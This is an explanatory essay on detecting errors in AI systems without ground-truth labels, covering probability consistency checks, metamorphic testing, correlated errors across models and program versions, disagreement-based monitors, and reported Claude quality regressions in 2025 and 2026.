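Suppose a model gives a 60% chance that a delivery will arrive by Friday and, in another conversation, a 55% chance that it will not. We can treat each probability as the price of a bet that pays $1 if it wins. A bettor who sells both bets at these prices takes in $1.15. Exactly one bet will win, so she pays out $1 and keeps 15 cents whatever happens. If the two prices had added up to less than $1, she could have made a certain profit by buying both bets.

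Such a set of bets is called a Dutch book. Bruno de Finetti proved that a bettor can find a Dutch book exactly when no single probability distribution fits all the stated probabilities. Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, build on this theorem and measure inconsistency by the largest profit the bettor can guarantee per dollar of bets. In the delivery example she has $2 of bets, so the measure is 7.5 cents.

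They also show that this profit equals the distance from the model's answers to the nearest consistent ones, which here are 52.5% and 47.5%. Each is 7.5 percentage points from the probability the model stated. The true probabilities are also consistent, so at least one of the model's answers must be off by at least 7.5 points. As with the disagreement bound for classifiers, we can prove this minimum error without knowing the outcome.

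### Chess, forecasts and bail

Since 1998, software engineers have compared a program's outputs on related inputs, a method called metamorphic testing. In *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023) applied the idea to tasks where people can't judge individual answers, either because the model is better at the task than they are or because nobody knows the truth yet.

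Their first test was on Leela Chess Zero, a program that plays chess better than any human. It scores each position from −1 for a certain loss to 1 for a certain win. If a player has only one legal move, making that move cannot change who is winning, so the score should stay the same. The score changed by more than 0.25 in 0.05% of 400,000 positions. Rotating or reflecting a board without pawns should not change the score either, but it did so by more than 0.25 in 0.6% of 200,000 positions.

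These failures are rare but can decide a game. In one position from a master-level game, Leela gave Black a 68% chance of winning and recommended a rook move. After Black made that move, Leela's estimate fell to zero. Searching eight times as many positions reduced the number of failures by a factor of only 3 to 6.6.

In the second test, Fluri and colleagues had GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 forecast future events. They scored each violation from 0 to 1 and counted those above 0.2 as strong. A negation violation is strong if the probabilities given for an event and its negation add up to less than 80% or more than 120%.

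| Rule | GPT-3.5 Turbo | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| An event and its opposite add up to 100% | 52.6% | 10.9% |
| Reworded questions get the same answer | 30.8% | 12.5% |
| Forecasts of a running total or a sports record move only one way over time | 42.0% | 16.0% |
| Bayes' rule | 68.6% | 58.8% |

Under Bayes' rule, the chance of A times the chance of B given A must equal the chance of B times the chance of A given B, because both products are the chance that A and B both happen. GPT-4 failed this rule more than half the time, although it was much better than its predecessor on the simpler rules. Random variation between runs explained less than a fifth of the strong violations in the rewording test.

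In the third test, GPT-3.5 Turbo decided whether to grant bail to 1,560 suspects, using both their original criminal records and altered versions. In 78 cases (5%), the model refused a suspect bail but granted it when the same suspect had a worse record. Such decisions are hard to defend, even though lawyers may disagree about who should get bail.

### How closely inconsistency tracks accuracy

Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, extended the forecasting test to ten rules and asked whether inconsistent forecasters are also inaccurate. Their betting measure assumes a market whose prices move as the bettor trades. If a model gives p to an event and q to its opposite, the guaranteed profit is

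−2 ln( √(p(1 − q)) + √((1 − p)q) )

The pair 60% and 55% scores 0.023. Paleka and colleagues count any score of 0.01 or more as a violation, which is roughly the score for 50% and 60%. The pair 89% and 1% also misses a total of 100% by ten points, but it scores 0.057 because the difference between 1% and 11% matters more than the difference between 50% and 60%.

The Brier score is the average squared gap between a forecast and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if not. Over all ten rules, the betting measure had a correlation with the Brier score of 0.62 on questions from forecasting websites and 0.49 on questions made from news articles. A second measure, which compares each violation with the expected random variation, correlated more strongly, at 0.85 and 0.66. The models' error rates on a general knowledge exam had correlations with the Brier score of 0.55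 and 0.38.

Results varied widely by rule. On the betting measure, a rule for conditional probabilities scored 0.92 on the first set of questions and 0.71 on the second, while negation scored 0.60 and −0.36. An operator who tested only negation could therefore pick the worse forecaster.

Andrews and Sarkar found a closer match in 15 models, including GPT-5.6 and Claude Fable 5. They asked each model about 14 related events, such as whether a stock's return the next day would fall in a certain range. They put each question in a separate session, as if different users had asked. The models' rankings by guaranteed profit and by Brier score had a correlation of 0.91. The profit ranged from 0.2 cents per dollar for GPT-OSS-120B to 20 cents for Mistral Small 3.2, while the Brier scores were all between 0.197 and 0.216. Inconsistency can therefore separate models that look almost equally accurate,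 though this result covers only one kind of question.

### Which inconsistencies have shrunk?

In *Existing LLMs Are Not Self-Consistent For Simple Tasks*, Lin, Tao and colleagues (2025) tested 12 models on order in time, positions on a map and family relations. For the first task, they asked each model to order every pair in a set of 20 items, then drew an arrow from the item it placed earlier to the one it placed later. If the arrows form a loop, the answers contradict each other. Their score estimates how many pairs must be reversed to remove all the loops. GPT-4o scored about 14% on a set from ancient history and 1% on a recent one, while the small model Llama-3-8B scored about 26% on both. In the family test, DeepSeek-R1 called the same person one relative's great-grandfather and another's grandmother.

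Newer models handle simple changes of wording well. In April 2026, Gu and Chen gave several models 350 sets of five related questions (*Controlled Reformulation Testing for Logical Consistency in Large Language Models*). When Gu and Chen only changed a question to the passive voice, the models answered both versions correctly in 94% to nearly 100% of cases. With a single added "not", the range was 92% to 99%.

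Stacked negations were harder. These are questions such as whether it is not the case that it is not true that cats are mammals. GPT-5.4 got all five answers right in only half of these sets, but in 94% of them when it reasoned at length first. The same extra reasoning cut its result on statements about "all" or "some" from 92% to 20%, because it answered "Cannot be determined" to 119 of 250 questions that had a definite answer. (A set passes only if every answer is correct, so a model that gave this answer five times would fail without contradicting itself.)

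The evidence on probabilities is mixed. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) reports that most models deal correctly with outcomes that exclude or imply each other. But in *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (2026), Yuan, Alur and colleagues found large violations in a forecaster that combined GPT-5.1 with web search. When they asked it separately for the probabilities of an event and its opposite, the mean squared error of the total was 0.047, equivalent to missing 100% by about 22 points. For sets of three or more outcomes, the error was equivalent to about 47 points.

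How an operator asks the questions strongly affects how consistent the answers are. When Andrews and Sarkar asked GPT-OSS-120B all 14 questions at once, almost all its inconsistency disappeared.

The best models now rarely contradict themselves over a reworded yes-or-no question or a single "not", but still do so over stacked negations and over probabilities estimated in separate sessions. The studies use different questions and thresholds, so we can't calculate a rate of improvement from them.

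### Finding related questions in live traffic

A researcher testing a model can choose logically related questions, but in a live service such questions may arrive months apart and from different people. Suppose a company's staff use a model to answer questions about supplier contracts. In March, a buyer asks whether the contract with Brandt Stationers renews automatically, and the model answers yes. In June, an accountant asks whether the same contract will lapse if nobody does anything, and it again answers yes. The two answers contradict each other, but neither employee sees the other's answer.

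One way to catch this is to have software reduce each stored answer to a short record with the subject (the Brandt contract), the attribute (what happens at the end of the term), the value, the date and the documents the model used. The software then compares only records with the same subject and attribute, because comparing every pair among 10,000 answers would take almost 50 million comparisons. Kang and colleagues' tool similarly compares outputs with the same identifier. A person or a second model still has to read the matched pairs to confirm that they conflict.

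Matching tests the answers that people received, so a proven contradiction means somebody got a wrong answer. But it can't test the answer to a question whose subject comes up only once.

The other way is to sample real questions and send the model extra ones. Yuan and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.7 write the opposite of each question, a full set of alternative outcomes, and a chain of events in which each implies the next. For example, a candidate who wins by at least 5% also wins by at least 1%. A judge model then rejected faulty sets, including 35 of the 404 sets of alternatives. The researchers reviewed 50 accepted sets of each kind and found no mistakes, but the fault rate for each kind could still be as high as about 6%.

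An operator should send these extra questions in separate sessions. If they share a session, the model's answers may agree even though two users asking separately would get conflicting ones. The extra calls cost money, and when two answers conflict, the wrong one may be the answer to an extra question, which no user saw.

### Innocent contradictions

In *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing*, Cho, Ruberto and Terragni (2025) ran about 560,000 such tests on GPT-4, Llama 3.1 and Hermes 2, using 36 rules. The answers broke a rule in 18% of tests. The researchers checked more than 900 of these violations by hand and found that only 62% were real faults.

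The most common cause of a false alarm was a change to the question that altered its meaning too much or too little. One rule, meant to introduce a harmless spelling mistake, turned "capital" into "apitpul" in a question about Chile. In other cases, both answers were right. For example, Charles II was both the son and the successor of Charles I. The comparison software also sometimes failed to match differently worded answers that both meant "unknown". *From Untestable to Testable* (2026) concludes that the ambiguity of language makes such false alarms hard to avoid.

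*Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) warns that a negated question beginning "Is it not correct that" can encourage a model to agree with the questioner. A "yes" answer is also ambiguous. Asking "Is it true that" and "Is it false that" instead avoids much of this problem.

The facts may also have changed. If the company signed a new contract with Brandt in May, the answers from March and June may both be right. The record therefore needs to include the date and the documents.

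Conflicts between answers given in different contexts are harder to judge. If the buyer and the accountant work in countries with separate Brandt contracts, the answers should differ. Other details should make no difference, but they sometimes do. Andrews and Sarkar added remarks from the user to their questions, and GPT-OSS-120B became significantly less consistent when the user mentioned having had coffee that morning or a phone battery at 70%. *Position* (Pres, Li and colleagues, 2026) points out that when a model adapts its answers to the user's opinions, each conversation may look fine on its own, and the fault shows up only when somebody compares them. An operator who dismisses every conflict between answers with different contexts would miss it.

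### From "consistent" to "correct"

A set of answers can be consistent and entirely wrong. Lin and colleagues imagine a model whose answers place every country at the North Pole and give each an area of one square metre. Paleka and colleagues note that a forecaster who assigns a probability of 50% to every question passes the negation and rewording checks.

The data of Cho and colleagues allow a more practical test, because they also knew the right answers to the original questions. Dividing their published shares gives the proportion of original answers that were wrong:

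| Task | Wrong when the check raised a flag | Wrong when the check passed |
|---|---|---|
| Answering questions about a text | 25% | 24% |
| Judging whether one sentence follows from another | 32% | 28% |
| Rating how positive a text is | 19% | 18% |
| Naming the relation between two things | 88% | 86% |

The published shares are rounded, so differences of a few points mean little. The share in the last row is also too high, because the data set accepted only one of several possible relations. Within each task, a flag hardly changed the chance that the original answer was wrong. Many wrong answers stayed the same when the question changed, and many flags came from a mistake on the altered question or from a false alarm. Most of these tests checked symmetry on older models, so tests of implication or sums might do better. But operators who use extra questions should not assume that an answer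 is correct because it passes.

Forcing answers to agree doesn't reliably make them correct. Yuan and colleagues describe a model that gives a candidate a 40% chance of winning by at least 1% and a 50% chance of winning by at least 5%. The nearest consistent forecasts are 45% for both. If the true chances are 40% and 30%, switching to 45% makes the first forecast, which was right, worse and the second better. The total squared error falls from 0.04 to 0.025. Moving to the nearest consistent set can never increase this total, because the true chances are also consistent. But a user who asked only the first question would get a worse answer.

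When Yuan and colleagues applied this correction to their forecaster, it removed every violation but improved the Brier score on the original questions by only 2.8%. A language model without special training also removed every violation but made the score 4% worse. A model they trained to read the reasoning behind the conflicting forecasts improved the score most, by 9.3%, but left some inconsistency. Without the reasoning, the improvement fell to 2.7%.

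Consistency can mislead even when it is used to compare whole models. *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025) found that models that gave the same answer to reworded questions tended to be more accurate among larger models (a correlation of 0.79) but less accurate among smaller ones (−0.51). In a medical test, *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (2026) found that the more self-consistent models were more vulnerable to mistakes. Larger models may not solve this, since *Too Consistent to Detect* (2025) reports that errors a model repeats every time do not become rarer as models grow.

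## When models agree, how likely are they to be right?

A model can give the same answer to several wordings of a question and still be wrong. Agreement between separate models should be better evidence that an answer is right, because when one model makes a mistake, the others may disagree with it. Their agreement is weaker evidence the more often they make the same mistakes.

### Three models, each wrong 10% of the time

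Suppose three models sort the same 1,000 invoices into goods and services, and each is wrong on 100 of them. If their errors are independent, all three will be wrong on about one invoice (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.1%), and all three will be right on about 729 (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 72.9%).

Now suppose 50 of the invoices have misleading wording and all three models get them wrong. Each model makes its other 50 errors independently among the remaining 950 invoices.

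| | Independent errors | 50 shared errors |
|---|---|---|
| Invoices on which all three agree | 730 | 858 |
| Agreed answers that are wrong | 1 | 50 |
| Chance that an agreed answer is wrong | 0.1% | 5.8% |
| Errors left after a majority vote | 28 | 58 |

When the models share errors, they agree more often, but an agreed answer is about 40 times as likely to be wrong. Someone who saw only the higher agreement would probably trust these models more.

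The company can find out which column applies by having a person check some of the invoices on which the models agree. In a sample of 200, that person would find about 12 wrong answers if the second column applies, and usually none if the first does. If they find none, the true share of wrong answers among all the invoices on which the models agree is probably below 1.5%.

### Five models that check a sixth

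A team at Stanford measured this for a commercial program that looks for bleeding in brain scans. Hospitals can't see inside such products, so Fang, Johnston and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Real-time Assessment of Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection AI*, trained five models of their own, with different designs, to do the same task. The five models read each scan alongside the product, and the monitor counts how many agree with it. These are the results for 2,919 scans:

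| | Product right | Product wrong |
|---|---|---|
| All five models agree with it | 1,479 | 138 |
| At least one disagrees | 848 | 454 |

The product was right on 80% of all scans, on 91% of those with full agreement, and on 65% of the rest. If we flag every scan without full agreement, recall is 77%, precision is 35% and the false alarm rate is 36%. All five models also made the other 23% of the product's errors. Most of these errors were on scans that showed either a very faint bleed or something that looked like one.

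Flagging almost half of all scans would be little use to a busy radiologist, so the team set stricter limits. If the product reports a bleed, the monitor warns when no more than two of the five models agree with the product. If the product reports no bleed, the monitor warns only when all five models disagree with it. The radiologist sees the result as red, yellow or green, according to Carey in *Stanford AIDE lab proposes radiology AI safety monitoring model*.

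How well this works depends on how common bleeds are. Where 5% of patients have one, as in outpatient clinics, warnings about reported bleeds could raise accuracy by 38% relative to the product alone, with false alarms on 0.14% of cases. For scans the product marks as clear, the possible gain was only 0.41%, with false alarms on 1.4% of cases, so those warnings may take more attention than they are worth. These gains assume that the radiologist corrects every error the monitor flags. The monitor needs no labels for new scans, but the team needed labeled scans to train the five models and choose the limits.

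### Programs that failed together

Engineers faced the same problem with ordinary software. In the 1980s, some proposed writing several versions of safety-critical programs and deciding each output by vote. Others proposed testing programs with little effort by running two versions on many cases and assuming the output was right whenever they agreed. Both ideas rely on separately written programs failing independently.

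In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson tested whether different versions of a program fail independently. Students at two universities wrote 27 versions of a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. Knight and Leveson ran every version on a million random cases and compared the results with those of a trusted program. Six versions never failed, and each of the others was right on more than 99% of cases. But two or more versions failed together on 1,255 cases, including two cases on which eight failed. That total is about ten times the roughly 126 expected if the versions failed independently.

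As far as anyone could tell, the students had not copied from each other, and every shared fault in the first analysis appeared in programs from both universities. One task was to decide whether three points lie on a straight line. They do if the angle between them is 0 or 180 degrees, but more than one student checked for only one of these angles. This mistake made one version fail 231 times and another 37 times, and the first version also failed in all 37 of those cases. Knight and Leveson suggest that some parts of a problem may be harder, so different people make mistakes in the same places. They also warn that their result comes from a single small program.

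In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with AI coding agents in place of students. They used five coding tools, 23 models and three programming languages, and 48 of the resulting programs passed the entry test. Two or more of these programs failed together on 429 of a million cases, compared with the 115 expected if the programs failed independently.

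The programs had to determine whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size. The most common fault was to calculate the circle that passes through all three points. If the points lie almost in a line, that circle can be enormous, although a small one would contain them. Changing the programming language often made no difference. Of 146 pairs of programs in different languages where both had failures, 81 failed on exactly the same cases.

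Voting still reduced the average number of failures per million cases, from 387 for a single program to 131 for a vote among three. That drop overstates the benefit for a typical program, though, because one very bad program produced more than half of all the failures and the other two in its group could usually outvote it. The worst groups of three still failed on 419 cases, since a vote can't correct a fault that two of the three programs share.

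### Correlated errors among language models

Language models can share errors for many reasons, including overlapping training data. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) looked at multiple-choice questions that two models had both answered wrongly. On one set, with 71 models and three wrong options per question, the two models chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong options at random. On another set, with 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%.

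Random choice is a low baseline for agreement on wrong answers, because one wrong option is often more plausible than the others. But the reason models choose the same wrong option hardly matters to someone relying on their agreement. Models from the same company had more similar errors, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies and had different designs. Replacing a weak second model with a strong one should therefore reduce the number of errors, but the two models may have a larger proportion of the remaining errors in common.

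These correlations also distort grading by LLM judges. When Kim and colleagues used one model's answers as the answer key, models less accurate than the judge scored too high, because their wrong answers counted as correct whenever the judge had made the same mistake.

More recent studies find the same pattern. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that models that got a legal question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. Some of that gap may come from weaker models outvoting stronger ones. On 98.4% of questions, at least one model had the right answer, but the votes alone did not show which model was right.

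*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports that the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters. Some correlation is unavoidable because a surprising event makes every sensible forecaster wrong in the same direction.

*When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) proves that how often three or more models all err together can't be calculated from how often each pair does. Suppose each of the three models is wrong on 100 invoices and every pair is wrong together on exactly 50. All three could be wrong on the same 50, in which case a majority vote would make 50 errors. Or there could be no invoice on which all three are wrong, if each model shares 50 of its errors with one of the other two and the remaining 50 with the other. A majority vote would then make 150 errors, more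 than the 100 a single model makes.

Chen also measured the difference with 67 models from 21 providers. All 67 models were wrong on 17 of 330 mathematics problems, or 5.2%, while a calculation from the pairwise correlations predicted 2.3%. With only 17 problems, the true rate could be from 3% to 8%. A mistake in the answer key would also look like an error by every model, so somebody should check those problems by hand.

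Models that get the same question wrong may still give different wrong answers, which a comparison would catch. Multiple-choice questions offer only a few wrong answers, so tests that use them may overstate how often shared errors would go unnoticed in open-ended work.

### Asking one model many times

An operator with only one model can ask it the same question repeatedly, because language models usually choose their words partly at random. Semantic entropy, which researchers introduced in 2023, measures how much the meaning of the answers varies. Software collects, say, ten answers and groups those that mean the same thing. If pᵢ is the share of answers in group i, then

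semantic entropy = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ

Ten answers with the same meaning have an entropy of zero, while ten answers split five, three and two among three meanings have an entropy of 1.03. A higher value suggests that the model is guessing, so its answer is more likely to be wrong.

Checking whether a model's repeated answers agree can't detect a mistake that the model makes every time. *Too Consistent to Detect* calls a wrong answer a self-consistent error if 15 more random answers all mean the same thing as the first. In families of models with 1 billion to 72 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), errors that vary between samples became much rarer as the models grew, but self-consistent errors did not, so they make up a larger share of the larger models' mistakes.

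The study tested several detectors on both kinds of error. The table gives each detector's AUROC (0.5 is equivalent to guessing), averaged over four models and two sets of questions. The classifiers in the last two rows were trained on one set of questions and tested on the other.

| Detector | Errors that vary | Self-consistent errors |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.88 | 0.46 |
| Probability the model assigned to the words of its answer | 0.75 | 0.56 |
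| Asking the model whether its answer is true | 0.79 | 0.66 |
| Classifier that reads the model's internal state | 0.89 | 0.75 |
| The same, combined with one that reads a second model's internal state | 0.92 | 0.83 |

Of the first three methods, semantic entropy was the best at detecting errors that vary and the worst at detecting self-consistent ones. This drop follows almost directly from the definition, because a self-consistent error has an entropy near zero, while a right answer sometimes varies a little. More worryingly, the other detectors also did worse on self-consistent errors, including the one with access to the model's internal state.

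A second model helped because it often did not make the same mistake. The larger Llama3.1-70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B made self-consistent errors. Kim and colleagues found a much higher figure, 60%, but they counted only questions that both models got wrong, and each question had just three wrong options. Here the questions were open-ended, and the larger model could also be right.

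For numerical estimates, we can separate what repetition removes from what it leaves. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) reports that one model's repeated estimates varied independently around an average error that was specific to the question. If that average error has a typical size s, the random variation has a typical size r, and we average N estimates, the typical error of the result is

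√(s² + r²/N)

With s = 3 and r = 4, one estimate is typically off by 5, and the average of 100 estimates is still off by about 3. Adding other models may not remove much of the remaining error. The average errors of two models had a correlation of 0.83, or about 0.65 on measures less affected by extreme values.

### A rise in disagreement as an alarm

Even if models share many errors, a change in how often they disagree can be a sign of trouble. This is the idea behind D3M (Disagreement-Driven Deterioration Monitoring), which Nguyen, Shui and colleagues (2025), in *Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels*, presented at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. It monitors a classifier in three steps:

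1. *Train.* The developer uses labeled cases to train a model whose last layer gives a range of plausible scores for each category instead of a single score. The average over this range determines the model's answer, and random draws from it produce alternative answers.
2. *Calibrate.* The software takes a batch of cases that were not used in training and draws 5,000 sets of alternative answers. For each set, it calculates the share of cases on which the alternatives differ from the model's own answers, and it keeps the largest share. It repeats this for 1,000 batches, which shows how much disagreement is normal.
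3. *Deploy.* The software does the same for a batch of live cases. It raises an alarm if the largest share is at or above, for example, the 95th percentile of the normal values.

If 95% of the normal values are below 13%, a live batch with 16% would set off the alarm. Only the first step uses labels, and the live system doesn't need the training data, which hospitals may be unable to keep for privacy reasons.

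The reasoning is that training data largely determine the answers to familiar cases, so the alternatives mostly match the model's answer. On unfamiliar cases, several answers may fit what the model has learned.

Nguyen and colleagues prove guarantees for an idealised, two-category version of the monitor, which searches all models that do well on the training data instead of drawing some at random. If a shift in the inputs is harmless, the false alarm rate is at most the level the operator chose, here 5%, plus a term that shrinks exponentially as the training data grow. If the shift is harmful, the monitor detects it with high probability given enough live cases, but only if the largest possible disagreement is higher on the live data than on the old data. Otherwise recall stays about as low as the chosen false alarm rate, however many cases the operator collects. This failure is less likely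 when the starting model is more accurate.

The proofs also assume that the right answer for each input has not changed. D3M uses only the inputs and a fixed model, so it can't detect such a change. If a new tax rule moved software licences from goods to services, the invoices would look the same and disagreement would stay at its normal level, but the model's answers for those licences would be wrong.

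The hospital test used records of more than 200,000 patients from seven hospitals. Nguyen and colleagues trained a model on data from before 2018 to predict whether a patient would die within 14 days, then ran it on each half-year of data up to 2021. The model's performance barely fell, and D3M raised few alarms, while several methods that look for any change in the data raised many.

They then created a harmful shift by training a model on patients aged 18 to 52 and adding patients over 85 to the test data. Deaths within 14 days were nearly ten times as common in the older group. The model's performance fell, and D3M raised more alarms as the share of older patients grew. The other methods also detected this shift, so D3M's main advantage in the hospital data was fewer false alarms. Both tests used past records, and a real change in a hospital's patients would probably be less extreme.

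Recall was erratic with small batches. On a heart disease data set, it averaged 38% with 10 cases, 25% with 20 and 69% with 50, and varied widely between runs. It reached 99% with 200 cases. These figures are probably optimistic, because Nguyen and colleagues chose settings partly for high recall on known shifts and left out runs with too many false alarms on normal data. An operator can also check for false alarms on normal data, but can't tune recall on a failure that hasn't happened yet.

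D3M also does not yet work for language models that classify by following a prompt, as Nguyen and colleagues note on the project's website.

### What makes a second source more independent?

A second source is useful if it is likely to be right when the first is wrong. Asking the same model again removes only random variation. Using a different model can help more. *Too Consistent to Detect* tested four other models as a second check for Qwen2.5-7B's self-consistent errors. A small model from the same family raised the AUROC from 0.825 to 0.836, and a small one from another family raised it to 0.845. A large model raised it to 0.869 if it came from the same family and 0.879 if it came from another, so size mattered more than family.

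Using a second model trained on different data can help if the first model's mistake came from its training data, but a different method may help more. A short program that adds up the line amounts on an invoice doesn't process text the way a language model does, though both will be wrong if they work from the same bad scan. Knight and Leveson point out that hardware designers look for causes that could make several parts fail together and change the designs to remove those causes, rather than relying on chance to make the designs differ.

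The best second source is often a record that no model produced. The fuel-based weight estimate on Flight 888T was similarly useful because the frozen sensors did not affect it. The study of Colombian law recommends grounding answers in the legal texts over taking a vote among models.

Even an outside record may depend on the model. Suppose the correct total on 1041.pdf is €1,440, but the model read €2,040 and the company paid that amount. The bank statement will then match the model's reading. The supplier's statement of account is a better check, because it will show an invoice for €1,440 and an overpayment of €600.

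## What do the logs of an AI service show when its quality falls?

The supplier's statement can expose a misread invoice because it comes from outside the company. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has also depended on outside evidence. In 2025 and again in 2026, users complained that Claude had got worse while Anthropic's own tests showed nothing unusual, and both times Anthropic eventually found real faults.

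### Three bugs in August and September 2025

Anthropic's *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025) describes three bugs that overlapped in the software that runs the models:

- *Wrong server.* From 5 August, about 0.8% of requests to the model Claude Sonnet 4 went to servers configured for much longer inputs. A routine change to the way Anthropic spread its traffic made this worse on 29 August, and two days later the share peaked at 16%. Once a request had gone to the wrong server, the user's follow-up messages usually went there too.
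- *Wrong characters.* From 25 August, a faulty setting on one type of chip sometimes gave a high probability to tokens (words or pieces of words) that should hardly ever appear. Thai or Chinese characters turned up in English answers, and syntax errors turned up in code. Anthropic reversed the change on 2 September.
- *Missing best token.* Claude calculates a probability for every possible next token and picks from the likeliest ones. To find these quickly, Anthropic used an approximate method, which sometimes returned completely wrong results. A patch from December 2024 had hidden this fault by accident. Engineers removed the patch in late August, believing that they had fixed the underlying problem.

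The third bug was especially hard to diagnose because the same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next, and the result could depend on whether debugging tools were switched on.

Anthropic says its evaluations, which are sets of test tasks, missed the decline partly because Claude often recovers well from isolated mistakes. Averages can also hide a fault that affects few requests. Suppose Claude normally solves 70% of tasks but only 35% on the wrong server. If 0.8% of requests go there, the overall success rate falls from 70% to 69.7%, a drop too small to notice. Comparing the two types of server would reveal the gap, and 100 tasks on each would be enough to rule out chance.

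Complaints led engineers to the bugs. On its public incident page, *Model output quality* (2025), Anthropic thanks users for detailed reports that helped to identify and isolate the bugs. But each bug caused different symptoms on different platforms, so the complaints seemed to contradict each other. Complaints rose sharply on 29 August, and Anthropic did not immediately connect the rise with that day's traffic change.

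InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) quotes a developer, Mike Hearn, who criticised an apparent lack of unit tests, which check one small piece of code at a time. His criticism is reasonable for the third bug, because a test can find the most likely tokens exactly and compare them with the approximate list. However, the bug appeared only with certain models and batch sizes, so a simple test might have missed it.

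### Three product changes in March and April 2026

The second episode concerned Claude Code, an agent that reads files, edits them and runs commands for programmers. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the complaints to three changes:

| Dates in 2026 | Change | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 4 March to 7 April | The default reasoning effort went from high to medium, to shorten long waits | Users found Claude Code less intelligent |
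| 26 March to 10 April | Software that should have deleted old reasoning once, after an idle hour, deleted it on every later turn | Claude became forgetful and repeated itself |
| 16 to 20 April | A new instruction limited text between tool calls to 25 words and most final answers to 100 | The quality of its code fell |

Anthropic had tested the word limits for several weeks without seeing a decline. It later removed lines from the instructions one by one and ran a broader set of evaluations, and one evaluation showed a 3% drop. A drop that small is easy to miss. If the success rate falls from 70% to 67% and each version attempts 500 separate tasks, the standard error of the difference is about 2.9 points, almost as large as the drop. For the drop to be three times its standard error, each version would need to attempt about 4,300 tasks.

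The deletion bug got past human and automated code reviews and several kinds of tests. It affected only sessions idle for more than an hour, and two unrelated experiments made it hard for staff to reproduce. They took over a week to find and confirm the cause. Anthropic credits the users who sent feedback or posted reproducible examples.

The programmer Simon Willison (2026) points out in *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* that the models themselves were not to blame. Anthropic had once used a similar fact to reassure people who complained about the older Claude 3. Willison quotes Jason Clinton, who explained that the model file never changes, so he could not see where drift could happen. The two later episodes show how it can happen, because a response also depends on the server, the code that picks tokens, the effort setting, the stored history and the standing instructions,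 and any of these can change while the model file stays the same.

### One user's 6,852 sessions

While Anthropic was investigating, a user named Ben Vanik had been analysing his own logs. *Extended Thinking Is Load-Bearing for Senior Engineering Workflows* (benvanik, 2026), which he published under his username, covers 6,852 session files and 234,760 tool calls from 30 January to 1 April 2026. Claude wrote the report from his data. The results became public through a complaint on the code-sharing site GitHub, from an account that PC Gamer's *AMD's senior director of AI thinks 'Claude has regressed'* linked to Stella Laurenzo, an executive at the chip company AMD.

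The main measure is how many files Claude read for each edit it made. A careful programmer looks at a file and the code around it before changing anything, so a fall in this ratio could mean that Claude was being careless. I added the last column, which I calculated from the number and percentage of edits without a recent read.

| Period | Reads per edit | Edits to a file not recently read | All edits (approximate) |
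|---|---|---|---|
| 30 January to 12 February | 6.6 | 72 (6.2%) | 1,160 |
| 13 February to 7 March | 2.8 | 3,476 (24.2%) | 14,360 |
| 8 to 23 March | 2.0 | 5,028 (33.7%) | 14,920 |

These differences are far too large to be chance, so something in Vanik's work with Claude had clearly changed. Other measures moved the same way. Between the first period and the last, visible self-corrections such as "oh wait" rose from 8.2 to 21.0 per 1,000 tool calls, and his interruptions of Claude rose from 0.9 to 5.9.

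The interruptions are the nearest thing to labels in this log, since each one marks a moment when the user thought something was going wrong. But an irritated user may interrupt sooner. In Hacker News' *Issue*, a forum discussion of the complaint, another user reported that the share of his messages containing swear words had more than doubled, and said that either the model had degraded or his patience had.

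### What else had changed?

Reads per edit is a soft expectation. An agent that writes a new file has little to read first, while one that hunts for a bug may read twenty files and change one line. The weekly figures show how much the ratio can move:

| Week beginning | Reads per edit |
|---|---|
| 26 January | 21.8 |
| 2 February | 6.3 |
| 9 February | 5.2 |
| 16 February | 2.8 |
| 23 February | 3.2 |
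| 2 March | 2.5 |
| 9 March | 2.2 |
| 16 March | 1.7 |
| 23 March | 2.0 |
| 30 March | 1.6 |

From the first week to the second, the ratio fell by 71%. That is as large as the fall from 6.6 to 2.0 that the report treats as proof of decline, yet both weeks belong to what it calls the good period. (The first week has only three days of data, which makes its figure less reliable.)

The next big drop came in the week of 16 February, more than two weeks before the first change on Anthropic's list. Anthropic had released a new model, Claude Opus 4.6, earlier that month. By default, the new model set the length of its own reasoning. This could explain the drop, but the drop would then reflect a difference between two models or settings rather than one model getting worse.

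Vanik's workload had changed too. He made about 80 edits a day through Claude in the first period and about 930 a day in the last. According to the report, he ran one to three sessions at a time in February, then five to ten or more across ten projects in early March. The new projects may have needed less reading, or he may have had less time to guide each agent. The extra sessions can't explain the February drop, though, because they came later.

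The mix of tasks can also shift across a whole service. Anthropic's economic research found that the share of Claude Code sessions spent on debugging fell by nearly half over seven months. If debugging involves more reading than other work, the average number of reads per edit would have fallen even if Claude had kept handling each kind of task the same way.

Anthropic's list of faults does not prove Vanik right. His data end on 1 April, so they cover only the first week of the deletion bug and none of the word limits. The lower default effort could still explain his figures, but he said in the Hacker News discussion that he was using maximum effort with the adaptive setting switched off. The February and March changes might both explain his figures if he chose those settings only after noticing a problem, but neither does if he had used them all along.

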